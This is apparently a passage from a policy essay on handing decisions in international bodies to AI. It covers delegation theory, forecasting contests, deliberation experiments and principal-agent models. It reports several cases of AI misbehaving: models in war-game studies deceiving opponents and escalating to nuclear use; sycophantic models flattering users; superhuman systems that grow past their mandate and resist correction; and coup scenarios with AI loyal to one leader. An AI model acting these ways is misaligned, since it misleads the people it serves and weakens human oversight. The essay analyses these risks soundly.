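One lesson is that delegation involves a trade-off. Congress and the courts lose the benefit of an agency's expertise if they interfere too much, but the agency may drift from its purpose if they interfere too little. Another lesson is that delegation should be limited. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. For an emergency fund, "rank applications by the deaths each grant would prevent within six months"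 might count as such a principle, while "spend the money well" would leave the machine to choose the aim.

Caputo also shows how courts oversee experts whose work they cannot judge. The courts check whether the agency considered all the evidence and whether it gave its true reasons rather than plausible ones invented afterwards. The law lets affected people comment before an agency makes a rule, partly because they know things the agency doesn't. The last lesson is that relying on somebody more competent is not always a mistake.

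Caputo's three examples are setting the thresholds at which AI companies must evaluate risks, assigning people to test systems for dangers, and dividing computing power among users. For the thresholds, an AI could do the research and propose a number, while an accountable human might still have to accept or reject it. This is much like what happened in Nepal, where analysts worked out the flood threshold and the Emergency Relief Coordinator endorsed it.

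These lessons depend on institutions that international bodies mostly lack. In the United States, a legislature can rewrite an agency's powers and courts can strike down its rules. Member states can rewrite a secretariat's mandate, but if a fund's algorithm passes over a village, there is usually no court that can hear the village's complaint. A body that wanted to delegate on Caputo's terms would have to create some of this oversight first.

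### Authority over people who cannot check it

Sætra's reply about transparency assumes that people can recognise good results without understanding how the machine achieved them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a case where they may be unable to. Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, imagines a system far more capable than any human institution, with authority over one limited area, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the system and must periodically renew its mandate. He assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He tests this arrangement against six conditions, each of which he considers necessary.

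| Condition | What it requires | What goes wrong | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for decisions | The reasoning exceeds what humans can follow | Needs new theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can inspect, question and penalise | All three powers weaken together | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Humans can correct it or shut it down | Nobody has shown how to hold a system this able | Depends on technical progress |
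| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | The gap in ability itself gives it uncontrolled power | Needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels cannot | It outperforms them almost everywhere, so its mandate grows | Better design may help |
| Resilience | Government survives its failure | Everything depends on one system | Better design may help |

Rost lists four structural failures, those of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience. On legitimacy, he says people might not understand a decision either because the method is secret or because the reasoning is beyond any human mind. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and its developer kept the method as a trade secret. Disclosure would largely solve that problem but not the second one, which Rost expects with a system whose whole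 advantage comes from thinking in ways that people cannot.

People could judge the system by its results instead of taking its decisions on trust, and Rost calls this the strongest case for AI government. But this requires a measure of success, and somebody has to judge whether the measure still reflects what people care about. If only the machine can judge that, people still have to trust it.

Under the philosopher Philip Pettit's standard of non-domination, people are unfree if somebody could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. The usual remedies are to replace officials or narrow their powers, but neither removes a gap in ability.

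Mandates can grow in three ways. Legislatures may hand over more areas because the first went well, a crisis may push the system past its limits, or the system may spread across the often vague boundaries between areas. Rost thinks firm legal limits and independent review might contain this, but his example from the European Union is not encouraging. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed law on collective action by workers, enough to force the European Commission to reconsider it. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so for lack of support among governments.

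Rost observes that safeguards which normally work separately would fail together under a far more capable ruler. A central bank may explain itself badly and still have to answer to legislators who can replace its leaders. But overseers could question, judge or contest what the more capable ruler does only if they could evaluate its work for themselves.

Rost tests a ruler that nobody can understand against conditions that require understanding, so he may seem to have decided the result in advance. He answers that the conditions are not biased towards one result, because existing institutions get varied results under them. This shows that the conditions are reasonable, but the ruler's failure to be legitimate still follows closely from how he defines it. The exercise is useful because it identifies which problems better design might solve.

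Machines can also cause trouble when they are barely more able than people. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates six arrangements for governing AI and finds legitimacy and non-domination already under strain in criminal sentencing, where COMPAS does little better than untrained volunteers. One person made all the ratings, and Rost acknowledges that his sample cannot separate the effect of able machines from that of weak institutions.

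He suggests limiting any such ruler to areas where people can judge it by outcomes. Forecasting is a good example, because a forecaster's record becomes public even if no one understands the method.

### Predicting facts

The forecasting platform Metaculus has run a series of contests between AI systems and its own professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 contest, 173 bots forecast 297 questions about events in the following months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. Ten professionals answered 99 of these questions, and the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecasts with those of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

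*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score for each season. A score of zero means the bots and the professionals did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
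| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, the bots score about −20 if they gave a 41 per cent chance to what happened and the professionals gave it 50 per cent. A gap of that size was normal in mid-2025 but had almost disappeared by summer 2026, when the professionals' lead was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). This does not prove that the teams are equal. In spring, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have had a modest advantage.

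Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in spring, and four did so in summer. Beyond a certain point, adding more bots to a team made its forecasts worse, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08. An international body that wanted many independent systems for redundancy would need to choose them by their records.

ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) made an early claim of parity with them on this test. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above their median forecast on questions from prediction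 markets and similar platforms. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would compare on newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions from them in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that sample worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, while in practice they work in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its objection to the old sample is sound, and the institute accepts it. However, its claim that the Metaculus professionals lead "by a large margin" no longer matches the scores above.

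Good Judgment's most interesting objection is that machines may be copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices its testers had shown it. The firm also describes a Financial Times test on American interest rates, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters were certain of a cut, market prices implied a chance in the low 90s, and the AI's forecast was briefly below 90. A single decision is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who says 100 per cent looks good whenever the event happens.

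Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, applied the same standard to human and machine forecasters. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found that none of those with enough resolved market questions had beaten the market price they were given. The Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. So neither humans nor machines clearly improved on the market price for these questions. Most questions that matter to a secretariat have no market, so contests in which forecasters have no price to copy are more informative.

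Many published claims of machine superiority deserve less weight because they rely on testing models on events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions such tests because information about the outcome often leaks into the model's research. Live contests avoid this problem, and machines have done well in them too. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported in August that a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now works with an AI forecasting company, but readers can check the results on the public leaderboard.

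These results strongly support giving machines a large part in predicting facts. They do not refute the argument that machines have no advantage in choosing for people who disagree, because that argument already allows for forecasts being right or wrong. They do weaken the hope that human experts will stay well ahead of machines on the factual questions in policy. But most of the evidence is about events a few months away, and a policy may take ten years to show its effects.

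UNBench, a test that Liang and colleagues published in 2025, also measures prediction, although its tasks resemble diplomacy. It draws on Security Council records from 1994 to 2024. Models must pick a likely co-sponsor for a draft resolution, vote as a given country would, predict whether a draft will pass, and write a delegate's statement. The test scores their answers against what governments did. A model with a perfect score would be an excellent adviser on how a vote will go, but the score would not show that it could vote more wisely than the governments did. Because the records are public, a model may also have seen some of the answers in training.

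### Finding wording that people accept

Tessler and colleagues tested a different skill in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about free and equal discussion. People in Britain were placed in small groups, and each person wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system picked a winner by simulated vote, then revised it after the members criticised it.

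More than 5,000 people took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The machine's statements were also clearer and more informative, and they did not simply ignore minorities. The advantage was small, however, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, so an experienced professional diplomat might be harder to beat.

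This result counts against a broad claim that machines have no advantage in collective decisions. It supports the narrower possibility that a machine could find a text all sides prefer to the current one. But the participants spoke only for themselves, and agreeing had no consequences for them. A delegate may like a compromise personally but be unable to accept it without new instructions from their government. Governments also sometimes agree on a phrase because each can read it differently, so a statement everyone accepts may not resolve the dispute.

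### Choosing among conflicting aims

Koster and colleagues came closer to the disputed question in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). In their online game, four players received unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew, and a rule set each player's share. The players had opposed interests because a rich player would want returns in proportion to contributions, while a poor player would want a more equal split.

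The researchers trained an AI to design a rule that would win votes, first using simulated players that imitated human behaviour. Real players then tried the AI's rule and a rival, and voted for one. The AI's rule beat the standard alternatives, including equal shares and returns in proportion to contributions. It rewarded people mainly for the fraction of their own money they put in, so a player who gave two coins out of two did better than one who gave two out of ten. It returned almost nothing to players who contributed little.

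Of these experiments, this one is the most direct evidence against the claim that machines cannot outperform humans at social choice. People with conflicting interests judged the options, and most preferred the machine's. But the machine won because the researchers had made votes the standard of success. With a different standard, such as the welfare of the poorest player, another rule might have won. A machine designed only to win votes may also exploit a minority if that pleases the majority. The researchers said they were not recommending "AI government". They tested something closer to a machine that drafts a rule for a group's members to adopt or reject.

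The results of simulated crises are harder to interpret because there is no vote at the end and no agreed standard. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play the leaders of nuclear powers against one another in 21 games. The models reasoned about their opponents with some skill and tried to deceive them, but at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose to give way. Newer models have since replaced the ones he tested, and the study cannot show that people would have done better, because no humans played the same games.

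In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues ran a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, and had language models simulate the same teams. The humans and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them significantly. Aggression isn't always a mistake, since a threat may prevent a war. But a government that let a model make such a choice would be accepting a tolerance for risk that it had not chosen and that might change with the wording of the briefing.

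### Diella and the Emirati cabinet adviser

Two governments have given a machine a place in the cabinet. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that its National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. The system would provide decision support by analysing decisions and giving technical advice, but would have no authority to decide. The announcement alone does not show whether its advice has changed anything.

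Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that Albania's information society agency first built Diella as a chatbot, with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and that the government later made it a minister. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it in September 2025 as a minister who would keep corruption out of public purchasing. If Diella had awarded contracts since then, Albania would now have a year of evidence about how a machine makes such decisions.

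Diella has apparently not done so. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, an undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, reports that the economy minister aims to bring AI into public purchasing by the autumn of the following year, which implies that it was not yet in use there. Diella has meanwhile acted as a presenter. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes a video message in which it introduced a new model of centralised purchasing, and 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama has announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to join it.

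Diella's first year also illustrates the weakness in Gooen's arithmetic. A machine that checks tenders is an independent safeguard only if the people who build and run it have no stake in who wins. According to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), investigators are looking into an alleged scheme to rig tenders at the agency that developed Diella, though the allegations remain unproven.

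## The case that whoever prepares a decision helps to make it

The Emirati cabinet adviser has no authority to decide anything, so the ministers formally keep all of theirs. Some people argue that the adviser still shares in their power because it helps prepare their decisions. A minister who reads a four-page summary of a thousand pages depends on whoever chose what to include, and can reject the recommendation without ever learning what was left out. This argument was first made about human officials, long before computers.

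### Weber's amateur

Weber attributed the trained official's advantage over politicians to knowledge. In Gerth and Mills's English translation, the political master, whether a monarch, a parliament or a whole people, is a "dilettante" facing an "expert". Officials add to their advantage by keeping what they know secret, and Weber thought a bureaucracy would welcome a poorly informed parliament because such a parliament is weak. In the extract that *Theoretical Genealogies* reprints, he also counts officials' knowledge of their office's rules as technical expertise.

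Delegates to the General Assembly often fit this description of the amateur. A diplomat from a small mission may cover several committees for a few years before moving on, while some of the staff have followed one subject for decades.

Machines could reduce or increase the official's advantage over the diplomat. A diplomat with a language model and full access to the files could learn the history of a budget line in an afternoon, and the official would lose part of that advantage. But if only the secretariat's system can read the files, whoever runs that system has the advantage. Weber's argument depends only on unequal knowledge, so it matters little whether the expert is a person.

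### Power through categories

Staff also influence how governments understand a problem. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, Barnett and Finnemore (1999) objected to theories that treat international organisations as empty shells through which governments act. They wrote that they had found no detailed study that supported this view. In their account, staff gain power by defining shared tasks, such as "development", and by creating categories of people, such as "refugee".

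A government that votes money for refugees has usually accepted a definition of "refugee" that someone else wrote. Under the main UN refugee treaty, a family fleeing persecution may qualify only if it has left its own country. E-International Relations' *Teaching International Organizations as Bureaucracies* quotes Barnett and Finnemore as saying that classification is "bound up with power". It adds that students find this hard to see because arguments over academic definitions seldom have practical consequences.

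Their book *Rules for the World* (2004) applies the argument to Rwanda in 1994. UN staff understood the killing as a civil war, and for civil wars the rules of peacekeeping prescribed neutrality and a ceasefire. That made intervention against a genocide look inappropriate. Powerful governments did not want to intervene, so classifying the killing as a civil war was probably not the main cause of the failure. But even though the Security Council kept its full formal power throughout, UN staff influenced what its members thought they were deciding.

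Machines depend on such categories too. At the UN's emergency fund, recording a crisis as a drought rather than a conflict may change the grant size that the statistical models show as normal.

### What a summary leaves out

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi class AI, bureaucracies and markets as social technologies, meaning systematic ways of organising relations among people. Each relies on what they call coarse-graining, which replaces a complicated reality with a simpler description that people can act on. Examples include census categories, prices and a language model's summaries. Such descriptions always lose information, and the loss can help some people and hurt others.

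Their example is the grain market in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load, which made a national market possible. But the owners of grain elevators mixed good grain with worse until the mixture only just qualified for the better grade, and profited at the farmers' expense. The farmers felt cheated but struggled to organise against a scheme that looked technical.

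Something similar could happen when a model condenses 193 governments' comments on a draft treaty. Farrell and Shalizi cite research suggesting that language models are good at finding broad patterns in public comments but weak at spotting rare comments that contain something new. They attribute this weakness to statistical training, which trades worse performance in rare cases for better performance in common ones. A model could therefore miss an odd objection from one small island state, which might be the most useful comment of all.

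This weakness is more serious in some models than in others, and a user can ask specifically for unusual comments. But any two-page summary of eight hundred pages leaves things out, whether a person or a model writes it. The difference, in Farrell and Shalizi's view, is that people can hardly tell which features of a text a language model has filtered out, so people harmed by the omission may be unable to say what went wrong.

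People will also adapt to a machine that reads their documents. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, and the officials responded by manipulating the figures. If the leaders turned to reports by language models, officials could start to shape the documents those models read. Governments that report to an international body on their own treaty compliance would have the same incentive. Farrell and Shalizi hesitantly bet that bureaucracies with AI will be harder to control than AI's promoters hope or its critics fear.

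### Emperors and their drafters

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how control could move to a machine without any change in the formal rules. Niu distinguishes the right to decide from the capacity to process information, and discusses three Chinese courts where emperors kept the right but lost much of the capacity.

- **Qin.** The chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and after that the others were too frightened to contradict him.
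- **Tang.** The emperors wanted faster military orders, so they had palace eunuchs carry documents around the slow civil service. The messengers came to decide which reports reached the emperor first.
- **Ming.** The founding emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380, and nobody could then handle all the paperwork alone. Secretaries began to attach a draft reply to each document. The emperor could still reject a draft, but writing a new reply took far more work than approving the old one.

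Niu compares these with three features of current AI systems. Developers train language models on human approval, which can teach a model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Search software ranks documents and passes only the top few to the model, so the user never sees the rest. Models also write fluent drafts, which are easier to sign than to check.

The Ming comparison is the closest. The Qin comparison is weaker than Niu suggests, because Zhao Gao frightened officials into contradicting what the emperor could see, whereas a flattering model produces answers that match what the user already believes. Both leave the decision-maker badly informed, but protecting witnesses would help only against intimidation.

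Niu also ran a small statistical test on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. After a country improved its online public services, a public database of AI failures was less likely to contain any incident from that country the following year. A 0.1 rise on the UN's index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in that chance. The estimate is imprecise (p < 0.10).

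Niu interprets the result as consistent with failures becoming less visible, but acknowledges that there may also have been fewer failures. The index measures how well a government delivers services online, which is very different from using AI to brief ministers. The test therefore adds little to the historical argument.

### Formal and real authority

Under stated assumptions, simple economic models can show how much control moves and whether losing it does any harm, which historical parallels cannot. Barnett and Finnemore doubted that such models suit international organisations, because the modeller must specify in advance what the staff want. Their warning is fair and applies to machines as well.

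In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Like Weber, they trace the difference to unequal information.

Suppose that a committee holds the formal authority over a choice among projects. It learns enough to choose for itself with probability *E*, and its staff learn enough with probability *e*. If the committee is informed, it picks its own favourite, which is worth *B* to it. If only the staff are informed, the committee approves whatever they propose, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The staff's favourite is worth *αB* to the committee on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their aims agree. If nobody is informed, nothing happens. The committee's expected payoff is therefore:

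*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B* − the cost of becoming informed

The staff have real authority in (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases, although the committee could overrule them every time.

The committee's effort depends on how good its staff are. Becoming informed is worth (1 − *αe*) × *B* to the committee, which falls as *e* rises. For illustration, let *α* be 0.6 and let the committee's cost be *E*² × *B*. Its best choice of *E* is then (1 − 0.6*e*) / 2. The table compares human staff who are informed half the time with a machine that is informed 90 per cent of the time. In the last column, the machine also halves the committee's cost of informing itself.

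| | Human staff | Machine that proposes | Machine that also helps the committee check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee chooses on its own information | 35% | 23% | 46% |
| Committee approves a proposal | 32.5% | 69.3% | 48.6% |
| Nothing happens | 32.5% | 7.7% | 5.4% |
| Committee's payoff after costs | 0.42*B* | 0.59*B* | 0.65*B* |

The committee rubber-stamps more than twice as often with the machine that only proposes, yet it is better off. A committee that cares only about results should welcome this loss of control. Someone would have reason to object only if they thought that members should make the choice themselves even when the results are a little worse, or that *α* is much lower than the committee believes.

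The last column matters more for practice. The same technology can move real authority towards the machine or back towards the committee, depending on whether it makes drafting or checking easier. The gain from checking depends on the committee having independent information. If members ask the drafting system whether its own draft is sound, the answer may only repeat the proposal.

Aghion and Tirole also identify conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, and international bodies meet several of them. Superiors investigate less when they are overloaded or the decision is urgent. Having many superiors can also weaken oversight, since each must do all the reading to be informed but gets only a share of the benefit. If 193 members with identical aims each faced the same burden of reading as in the example, the chance that even one of them was informed would fall from 23 per cent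 to about 17.

Real member states disagree. Aghion and Tirole think this could lead members who distrust one another to check more carefully, or it could let the staff play them off against each other.

### An honest test with a chosen result

Blind approval of a proposal depends on ignorance, but *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that an adviser can also steer a committee that understands exactly what the adviser is doing. The paper's example is a prosecutor and a judge, but the same arithmetic applies to a treaty with inspections.

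Suppose 300 of 1,000 industrial sites are violating the treaty, and nobody knows which. The committee orders an inspection of any site that is at least 50 per cent likely to be in violation. Without further information it inspects none, since the likelihood for each site is only 30 per cent. If it had the results of a perfect test, it would inspect the 300 violating sites. The adviser wants as many inspections as possible and may choose the test, but must report every result truthfully.

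The adviser's best test flags all 300 violators and 300 of the 700 compliant sites. A flagged site then has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being in violation, so the committee inspects all 600. In general, if the share of violators is *p* and the committee's threshold is a higher figure *t*, the adviser can get *p* / *t* of the sites inspected, which here is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 per cent.

Nobody has lied, and the committee has not misjudged the odds. But if it considers inspecting a compliant site as bad as missing a violating one, it has gained nothing from the test. Without the test, it would inspect no sites and be right about the 700 compliant ones. With the test, it correctly inspects 300 sites and correctly ignores 400, also 700 in total. The owners of the other 300 compliant sites are worse off because their sites are now inspected. Lauwers and Van Cayseele's *Who is afraid of Bayesian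 persuasion?* makes the same point about innocent defendants.

The adviser in this example could be a secretariat that wants more fieldwork, or a company that sells the inspections. Either would need to know the committee's threshold precisely. Robertson finds that the original result depends on the prosecutor knowing precisely how much the judge dislikes convicting an innocent person. If the committee's real threshold were 51 per cent, a test designed for 50 per cent would produce no inspections, so a careful adviser would leave a margin and get fewer than 600 inspections. The adviser also needs a reputation for honest reporting. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a sender who may be able to tamper with a report, and finds that the sender's messages are less persuasive when institutions are weaker.

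The committee can defend itself by announcing a stricter standard than its own. If it refuses to inspect any site with less than a 75 per cent chance of a violation, the adviser can get at most 0.3 / 0.75 of the sites inspected, or 400, of which 300 are violators. The committee then treats 900 sites correctly instead of 700. But it has to keep to that standard even when it sees a site with a 60 per cent chance, which it would like to inspect.

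### When keeping the decision costs more

An adviser often gives just an opinion, which the committee cannot verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information such advice can convey when the adviser's goals differ slightly from the decider's.

Suppose the right size for a grant is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10 million. The adviser knows the right size, but the committee does not. The adviser always wants to give $1 million more than the right size, which is a bias of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The committee's loss is the square of its error, so large errors count far more than small ones.

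The adviser cannot credibly report exact figures in this situation. If the committee believed every number, the adviser would add $1 million to each. The committee would learn to subtract it, and the adviser would then have reason to add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser reveals only which of a few intervals the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof and supplies a correct version, but the theorem stands.

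With a bias of 0.1, at most two intervals are possible. The adviser says either "below $3 million" or "above $3 million", and the committee pays the midpoint, $1.5 million or $6.5 million. When the right grant is $3 million, the adviser would like $4 million, which is equally far from both payments. When the right grant is below $3 million, the adviser prefers the smaller payment, and when it is above, the larger one, so the adviser has no reason to lie.

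The committee's average loss depends on how it uses the adviser:

- With no advice, it always pays $5 million, and its loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.
- With advice, its loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12, or about 0.031.
- If it hands over the decision, every grant is $1 million too large, and its loss is 0.1², or 0.010.

The typical (root-mean-square) errors are about $2.9 million, $1.8 million and $1 million, so the committee does best by handing the decision to someone it knows to be biased.

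Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this holds generally as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the decider's uncertainty. An adviser who makes the decision uses everything he or she knows but overshoots slightly. A committee that keeps the decision avoids the overshoot but loses most of the detail, because it cannot trust exact figures from the adviser. When the adviser's bias is small, losing the detail does more harm than the overshoot.

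| Bias | Intervals the adviser can convey | Loss if the committee decides with advice | Loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Once the bias reaches 0.25, the committee learns nothing from the adviser and might as well pay $5 million every time. Letting the adviser decide is still better than that as long as the square of the bias is below 1/12, which means a bias below about 0.289. An adviser who wants $2.9 million more than the right amount is therefore slightly too biased to be given the decision.

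The result depends on the type of decision. A grant can be any size, but many international decisions are yes or no, such as whether to send a mission. *Accept or Reject* finds that for such choices an uninformed decision-maker gets the same outcome by listening to an adviser as by letting the adviser decide. A committee therefore does no worse by keeping such a decision, but it gains no real control.

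Dessein's model also takes the adviser's knowledge as given. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2016) lets the adviser choose what to learn. An adviser with full authority studies only what he or she cares about, while one who has to persuade a committee also studies what the committee cares about. Dessein's comparison leaves out this reason for the committee to keep the decision.

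### Opposed advisers, evidence and vetoes

A committee can also ask someone else for advice. *A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, analyses a decider who consults two informed experts in turn. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. With opposed biases, a further round of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

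In the grant example, the committee might hear from a relief agency that wants $1 million too much and then from a budget office that wants $1 million too little. The budget office has a reason to expose any exaggeration by the agency, and the agency can respond if the office's figure is too low. If the debate revealed the exact need, the committee's loss would fall to zero, compared with 0.010 if it handed over the decision.

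This works only if both experts know the facts and do not collude. International bodies already have some opposed advisers, because governments that pay for a programme and those that benefit from it have different reasons to read the same report. Two copies of one language model would be a poor substitute, since they would probably err in the same direction.

Checking the evidence is another remedy. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with Grossman and Milgrom's earlier one, in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Suppose the relief agency can prove the size of any need in whole millions. If the need is $10 million, the agency will prove it. Silence then implies a need of at most $9 million, so an agency with a $9 million need will also show its proof, to keep the committee from assuming the need is smaller.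 The same reasoning applies at each lower amount down to zero, so the committee always learns the size of the need.

This argument fails if the committee does not know what evidence the adviser has. An agency can plausibly claim to have no survey of a remote district. Likewise, when a machine has searched 10,000 documents, its readers cannot tell whether a missing fact was absent from the documents or ranked too low to appear. Checking a summary's cited sources does not show what it omits. Niu proposes that systems keep a record of the documents they retrieved and then excluded, with a standard reason for each, so that reviewers could look for patterns in the omissions.

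A committee might instead let the adviser decide but keep a veto. Dessein found that a veto usually lowers its holder's expected payoff unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This result assumes that the committee knows the adviser's bias and that the adviser makes no other kind of error, and a veto is most valuable when these assumptions are false.

Suppose a machine awards the grants with its usual bias of 0.1, but a fault occasionally makes it miss by the full $10 million. Suppose also that the committee would have caught every such fault if it had kept the decision. The loss from a fault is 1, compared with 0.010 on an ordinary grant, so a fault rate of only about 2 per cent raises the machine's average loss to 0.031. That removes the whole advantage of putting the machine in charge. If the committee would have missed the faults as well, keeping the decision does not protect against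 them.

These losses also measure only how far a grant is from the right amount. They do not include the value of a government's right to refuse something it never agreed to, and the argument that decisions bind because of who made them depends on that right. A government could therefore accept every number in the table and still insist on a veto.

### When the adviser is a machine

Crawford and Sobel's adviser adapts to the committee's distrust, but a machine with fixed behaviour does not. If a system always recommends $1 million too much, the committee can subtract $1 million from each recommendation and lose nothing. It can also measure the bias by running the system on thousands of past cases, which no human adviser would agree to. This makes a machine a better adviser than the model predicts, provided it behaves in use as it did in the tests and the past cases have known right answers.

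The advantage disappears if the people behind the machine adapt. A company whose customers like large grants could retrain its system once it noticed that committees were subtracting $1 million. Crawford and Sobel's reasoning would then apply to the company, whose interests would be shaping the advice.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's model fits a machine even better than it fits a prosecutor, because their conclusion depends on results being reported honestly. A prosecutor will be tempted to bury a disappointing result, while a published test that nobody can alter gives the same answer regardless of who likes it. A committee that asked only whether an automated test reported its results accurately would therefore miss the main danger. It would also need to ask who set the test's rate of false alarms and what they wanted.

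By contrast, one of Aghion and Tirole's arguments for handing over formal authority mostly does not apply to language models. They argue that subordinates work harder when nobody can overrule them. A language model does not put less effort into a report because a committee rejected the last one. The officials or contractors who maintain it might, but that is a reason to give people responsibility, which does not require giving the model any authority.

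Language models tend to agree with their users, which does not fit any of the three models, where the adviser wants something definite, such as a larger grant or more inspections. A flattering system has a different bias for each person who asks. If 193 delegations consulted the same system about a draft treaty, each might become more confident in its starting position, and the talks would become harder even though nobody had tried to steer them. Farrell and Shalizi raise a related worry that officials could get the answers they want from an organisation's model by choosing their words carefully.

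The models also begin after somebody has defined the choice. In the grant example, the committee knows it is choosing an amount between $0 and $10 million, and its only possible mistake is choosing the wrong amount. Barnett and Finnemore were concerned with an earlier stage, when somebody describes the situation as a shortage that a grant would relieve. If the problem is actually a closed border, an unbiased adviser and a well-informed committee could agree on the right amount and still leave people hungry.

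## The case for keeping human officials

A relief officer working near that closed border could have told the committee that more money would not help and refused to sign the request for it. People who want to keep human officials think that objecting, refusing and dealing with people in person are part of the job, and that an organisation would lose these if it replaced its staff with machines, however well the machines write. Most of them have national governments in mind, but a secretariat differs from a government in ways that weaken some of their arguments and strengthen others.

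### Orders that need many people

A policy takes effect only if officials, often thousands of them, carry it out, and the same officials supply much of what the policymaker knows. Any of them can object, leak, resign or work slowly. This gives leaders a reason to avoid orders that their staff would find outrageous.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that even dictators have had to reckon with subordinates who might refuse orders. One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor. But the refusals caused an uproar that badly weakened Nixon, who resigned ten months later.

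Davidson and his co-authors fear that a leader could replace human officials with AI systems loyal to one person. In one of their scenarios, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch and instructs it to put presidential directives first and check only minimally whether they are legal. Some officials resign in protest and the press objects, but the courts allow it. After that, there may be nobody left to refuse an unlawful order. The scenario assumes AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as strategic planning and public administration.

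Bullock, Hammond and Krier share this concern in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They borrow the idea that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a state too weak to keep order and one too strong for society to restrain. Machine officials could push a state out of the corridor by putting control in very few hands. But the paper also lists a benefit of obedient machines: they would reliably pass the legislature's wishes on to government agencies. Human officials sometimes pursue their own aims instead, and obstruct lawful decisions as well as unlawful ones.

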